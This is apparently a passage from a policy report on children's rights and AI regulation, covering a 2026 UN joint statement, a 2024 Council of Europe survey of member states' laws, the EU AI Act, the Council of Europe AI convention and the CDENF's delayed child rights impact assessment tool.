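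UN bodies have begun to coordinate their advice. ITU (the UN's telecommunications agency), UNICEF, UNESCO, the Committee on the Rights of the Child and others signed the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (ITU, 2025). According to CADE, a project on civil society and digital policy, they issued it in Geneva in January 2026 with the backing of more than 50 organisations. The signatories ask states and companies to carry out CRIAs, involve children at every stage of AI policy and design, and assess AI's environmental impact in relation to children's rights. Each of these was a minority position, or nearly absent, in the 13 earlier documents.

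The statement is more cautious about autonomy. The ITU and its co-signatories insist that limits on children's access to information be lawful, necessary and proportionate. But they ask companies to get consent from parents or other caregivers before collecting a child's data, whereas the Scottish schoolchildren had wanted adults to ask them. The consent request does not distinguish between a child of five and one of 17.

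UNICEF now offers companies a practical toolbox for carrying out CRIAs of digital products, with a spreadsheet and step-by-step instructions. However, participants in a workshop described in UNICEF's *From principles to practice* agreed that children's voices mattered but were unsure when to consult them, whether to involve them in testing, and whether talking to caregivers or using synthetic data might be safer. UK public bodies expressed much the same uncertainty in 2021, and more guidance has evidently not removed it.

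Ireland's Ombudsman for Children's Office published its children's rights review of AI in 2025. Mahomed and colleagues would have excluded it from their comparison because it comes from a national body. Such reviews can help with one problem they found, that international recommendations are vague, because a national office can direct its advice to a particular government and its laws. The Irish review does not help with the regional imbalance, since Ireland is another wealthy European country. The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy is more relevant to that imbalance, and the 5Rights Foundation used it as a source for the code.

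None of the new documents creates a legal duty by itself. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* states that no country has comprehensive regulation of AI specifically for children. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Motion*, UNICEF's rapid review of governments' different approaches to regulating AI in general, concludes that it is too early to tell which will protect children's rights best.

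## The 2024 Council of Europe study of national law

Most of the documents in the 2023 comparison were non-binding guidance for governments. In a mapping study for the Council of Europe, Aitken, Mahomed, Briggs and Atabey then examined which member states had binding rules on AI and children's rights in their national law, and whether the others thought they needed any.

### Commission and survey, 2022 to 2023

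The Council of Europe adopted a strategy on children's rights in February 2022 and launched it at a conference in Rome that April. Participants identified three problems: countries lacked laws on AI and children's rights, developers often designed systems without considering those rights, and research on how AI affects children's development was scattered.

The Steering Committee for the Rights of the Child (CDENF), the intergovernmental committee that carries out the strategy, therefore wanted to know whether Europe needed binding rules. It brought in the Turing team as consultants. The Council of Europe had first proposed a broader study of the main human rights challenges that AI poses for children, but the final study dealt mainly with law.

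The CDENF and the Turing developed the questions together. The committee's secretariat sent the survey to member states in July 2023, with a deadline of 13 October, and passed the answers to the Turing. Turing researchers analysed them and did the desk research on international standards.

The survey had 53 questions in five parts. An opening question sorted states by whether they had a law on AI and children's rights, only guidance, or neither, and each group then answered its own set of questions. States could add comments in the last part. Sixteen of the 46 member states replied. Ten were in the EU: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal and Slovenia. The other six were Albania, Armenia, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. The UK sent some general information but did not complete the survey.

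### Laws and guidance in the 16 states

Only Portugal reported a legal framework on AI and children's rights, the Portuguese Charter on Human Rights in the Digital Era, which its parliament approved in 2021 and amended in 2022. Article 9 ties the use of AI and robots to the EU's founding values, especially non-discrimination. Article 20 gives children a right to special protection and care in cyberspace. It also gives them freedom to express opinions and to receive and share information, in accordance with their age and maturity.

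The charter has one article on AI and another on children, Article 20, which does not mention AI. A parent who wanted to challenge a school's automated grading system, for example, would have to argue from both articles together. The charter also does not recommend an impact assessment for children's rights. The survey's only positive answer therefore refers to a general digital rights law with a short provision for children.

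Seven states had neither law nor guidance on the subject: Albania, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Iceland and Slovenia. Five had only guidance: Armenia, Belgium, Finland, Switzerland and Türkiye. Finland, for example, pointed to UNICEF's guidance on AI for children. Aitken and colleagues do not explain why Hungary, Latvia and Norway appear in neither group. Latvia and Norway said elsewhere in the survey that existing law covered the subject, so they may not have fitted the categories.

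The study gives two different counts of national AI strategies that explicitly mention children. The text and a chart list three (Portugal, Norway and Hungary), while the country table adds Germany as a fourth. The chart also shows five states with no AI strategy where the table shows four, so Germany seems to be the fifth. Germany published an AI strategy in 2018, which suggests that the table is right about Germany. However, the table also lists Iceland among six states whose strategies cover children implicitly, for instance as a vulnerable group, while according to the text Iceland's strategy does not refer to children even implicitly. On either count, at least 12 of the 16 states had no strategy or had one that did not explicitly mention children.

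Among the states that answered a question about international standards, 77% cited the UNCRC and 69% cited General Comment No. 25, so ignorance of the standards does not explain these results. Six states, including France and Germany, said they knew of the UNCRC but had no law or guidance applying it to AI.

### Whether existing law is enough

Of the 16 states, three agreed that the UNCRC alone is a sufficient legal framework for children's rights in relation to AI, three disagreed and three were undecided. Two gave another answer and five gave none.

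The states were slightly more sceptical about the GDPR. Two considered it sufficient to protect children's privacy in relation to AI, four disagreed and three were undecided. Three chose "other", and three said they were not party to the GDPR.

Norway made the clearest case for relying on existing law. Its legislation is technology-neutral, meaning it applies whatever tools people use, and Norway argued that the legislation can therefore cover new technologies as they appear. Latvia thought its laws were working and that the EU AI Act, then still under negotiation, would complement them. One state that considered the UNCRC sufficient pointed out that privacy, the child's best interests and protection from harm are all relevant to AI.

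Germany identified two gaps in the GDPR. The regulation does not require companies to verify a child's age, and it relies partly on consent, which is hard to give meaningfully when nobody can foresee how a company will use the data. A parent might agree to let a reading app store a child's mistakes without expecting the company to use them later to train a different product. Another state, which had adopted the UNCRC into its own law, called the treaty a good base but said additional legislation on children and AI would be needed.

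Part of this disagreement is about when the law should intervene. A general ban on discrimination already applies to a council whose software singles out poor families. But somebody has to notice the pattern and complain before the ban can be enforced, and the families may not know that the council used software. A law specific to AI could require the council to test the system beforehand and tell families about it. General laws can include such duties too, as the GDPR does with its impact assessments, so Norway's position is defensible if its laws do enough to prevent harm.

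The GDPR also lets states choose the age at which children can consent to online services processing their data. The default is 16, and states may set it as low as 13. Four respondents had set it at 13, four at 15 and two at 16, while Albania, which is outside the EU, reported 18. Belgium was concerned about how these differences affected services that operate across borders. A 14-year-old could agree to an app's terms in Belgium but would need a parent's consent in France.

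Many governments said they would not consider a national law until the EU had completed the AI Act and the Council of Europe had completed its convention on AI. Iceland, Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, also intended to follow the AI Act. Waiting had practical advantages, since a law drafted in 2023 might soon have needed rewriting. Iceland also said that small countries struggle to keep up with AI and have to learn from others. But Aitken and colleagues warned that aligning national law with international texts could still leave gaps in protection for children.

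Most respondents had not considered the subject in much depth. The obstacles they cited most often were getting different agencies and professions to cooperate, and understanding how AI affects children's rights.

### Limits of the survey

In the survey, 15 European governments could not identify a dedicated law in 2023. The survey can't show how common such laws were across the Council of Europe, because 30 states, including Italy, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, did not complete it. If the states that replied were more interested in the subject than the rest, dedicated laws could be even rarer than one in 16. But the states that didn't reply may also have had relevant rules. The UK, for instance, has a statutory code on how online services should handle children's data, including for profiling.

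The percentages make the results look more precise than they are. Each 19% represents three governments, and if one of them had answered differently, the result on the UNCRC would not have been evenly divided. The answers also depended on what officials counted as a framework for AI and children's rights. Portugal counted its charter, while Norway did not present its general laws as such a framework, though it believed they covered the matter.

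Some answers are hard to reconcile. Germany said that a major reason it had no dedicated framework was the belief that data protection law was sufficient, but elsewhere in the survey it described gaps in that law. This may be because the respondent's own view differed from the prevailing view in government. The researchers relied on written answers and desk research, and follow-up interviews might have cleared up such cases.

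The survey also closed before the EU and the Council of Europe finished the texts many respondents were waiting for. Aitken and colleagues recognised that someone would need to survey the states again once both were available.

### Recommendations

The study makes four main recommendations:

- Organisations should carry out child rights impact and risk assessments of AI systems. They should weigh a system's benefits and limitations, reduce any harm, decide who will monitor the system afterwards, and publish a summary that children can understand.
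- Governments should base future AI laws on children's rights and set out the responsibilities of companies, developers, caregivers and others.
- Governments should involve children while drafting these laws and after they take effect.
- Public campaigns and schools should teach children and adults about the ethical problems of AI, such as profiling and discrimination by algorithms.

The study addresses the risk that education could shift responsibility onto children. Aitken and colleagues insist that public authorities and companies have the duty to make online systems safe for children. Children should know their rights and be able to tell developers what they think, but a child who has had lessons on profiling still cannot inspect a recommendation system or change how it works.

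The study also called on states to review their laws and urgently reform any that fell short. It based this call on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Under the European Court of Human Rights' case law, a state must actively secure this right as well as refrain from violating it. The call therefore has a firmer legal basis than most of the guidance in the 2023 comparison.

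The survey supports the recommendation on impact assessments only indirectly, by showing that many officials did not understand how AI affects children's rights. The structured list of questions in an impact assessment could help them. The states' replies did not show that they wanted such assessments, and the one existing legal framework did not recommend them.

### The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

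Both of the international legal texts that some states had been waiting for came out in 2024, but neither covers children in much detail. The 5Rights Foundation reviewed them that December in *Feasibility, timeliness and pertinence of elaborating a Child rights impact assessment tool* (2024), a concept note for the Council of Europe's CDENF.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, cites the UNCRC and General Comment No. 25 in its recitals, the opening passages that explain a law's purpose. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit people's age-related vulnerabilities if this distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Article 7 makes age one of the factors to consider when adding systems to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which carry stricter obligations. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to consider whether those systems may adversely affect people under 18.

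The 5Rights Foundation's main objection was that an effect on children does not by itself make a system high-risk under the Act. The Act also does not name risks to children among the "systemic" risks of general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind most chatbots. Its high-risk list does include some educational uses that affect children, such as deciding admissions and assessing pupils, but a companion chatbot popular with 13-year-olds is not necessarily on it.

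Other EU laws cover some of what the AI Act does not. The review by OCO, the Irish children's ombudsman, covers the AI Act together with the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and EU rules on audiovisual media and child sexual abuse. The academic study *How the EU Safeguards Children’s Rights in the Digital Environment* also covers both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. A recommendation system on a video platform may fall mainly under the Digital Services Act.

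Article 18 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires states to "take due account of any specific needs and vulnerabilities" of children and people with disabilities when respecting their rights. According to the explanatory report, the drafters considered General Comment No. 25, but Article 18 does not specify what a state must do for children, such as carrying out an impact assessment or consulting them.

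The convention is also weaker on companies than on governments. States must apply its obligations to public authorities and companies acting for them, but have more freedom in how they address risks from other companies. The 5Rights Foundation criticised this in *AI Treaty recognises child rights, fails on corporate oversight* (2024), soon after the convention's adoption. The difference matters for children because private companies make many of the systems they use most. The convention is better suited to cases such as a council's use of AI in social services.

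The convention was not yet in force in mid-2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, and takes effect just over three months later, according to the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced, but does not count towards the three because it is not a member state. Albania became the 21st signatory in June. Signing signals an intention to join, but most of the convention's obligations bind a state only after it has ratified the convention and the convention has entered into force.

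### The CDENF's impact assessment tool, 2024 to 2026

The CDENF took up the recommendation on impact assessments within months. In its concept note, the 5Rights Foundation proposed "CRIA+", a child rights impact assessment (CRIA) designed for AI. According to the note, the mapping study found no legal frameworks on AI and children's rights, a claim that overlooks Portugal. The case for the tool depends more on a gap in existing methods, since general AI assessments cover little about children and general CRIAs cover little about AI.

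The tool would begin with an overview of the principles that apply to AI and children. It would then take organisations through each stage of a system's life, from design to retirement, setting out questions to answer and when to involve children. It would apply when developers train a system on children's data, when children use the system, or when its outputs affect them. A table or set of case studies would link features of AI to the rights they might harm or support. An official assessing a system that predicts neglect, for example, could look up the known risks of using old family records.

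In December 2024 the CDENF approved the note and agreed that the tool would be non-binding, according to the Council of Europe's *Tenth plenary meeting* (2025). The tool would complement HUDERIA, the general human rights method that Turing researchers had developed for the Council of Europe. The committee wanted to adopt the tool by the end of 2025.

Work began on schedule. The 5Rights Foundation presented the first elements in April 2025, and the secretariat prepared four children and young people from Ireland and Italy to take part in the consultation, according to the Council of Europe's *Eleventh plenary meeting* (2025). But in July the secretariat warned that ongoing work on HUDERIA could delay the children's tool. The committee's bureau, a small group that steers its work between meetings, extended the deadline by two years, to the end of 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *15th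 Bureau meeting* (2025).

By November 2025 the CDENF was discussing the elements of a "possible" tool. It told the secretariat to continue the work in close cooperation with the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which was responsible for HUDERIA, according to the Council of Europe's *Twelfth plenary meeting* (2025). That committee's successor was still working on HUDERIA in April 2026. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) describes five additional components, none of them ready for adoption, including guidelines for public bodies buying AI. The CDENF's June 2026 agenda had no separate item on the tool, and the session on technology dealt with social media and mental health, according to the Council of Europe's *Thirteenth plenary meeting* (2026).

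Coordinating the two methods makes sense because a children's tool that conflicted with HUDERIA would add to the confusing guidance that the ITU and its co-signatories wanted to see consolidated. The drawback is that governments are buying and using AI systems in the meantime.

They can assess those systems without waiting for the CDENF. The 5Rights Foundation published a design code for children and AI in 2025 that covers many of the same topics. The CDENF's tool would also be voluntary, but governments might take it more seriously if their own representatives had approved it.
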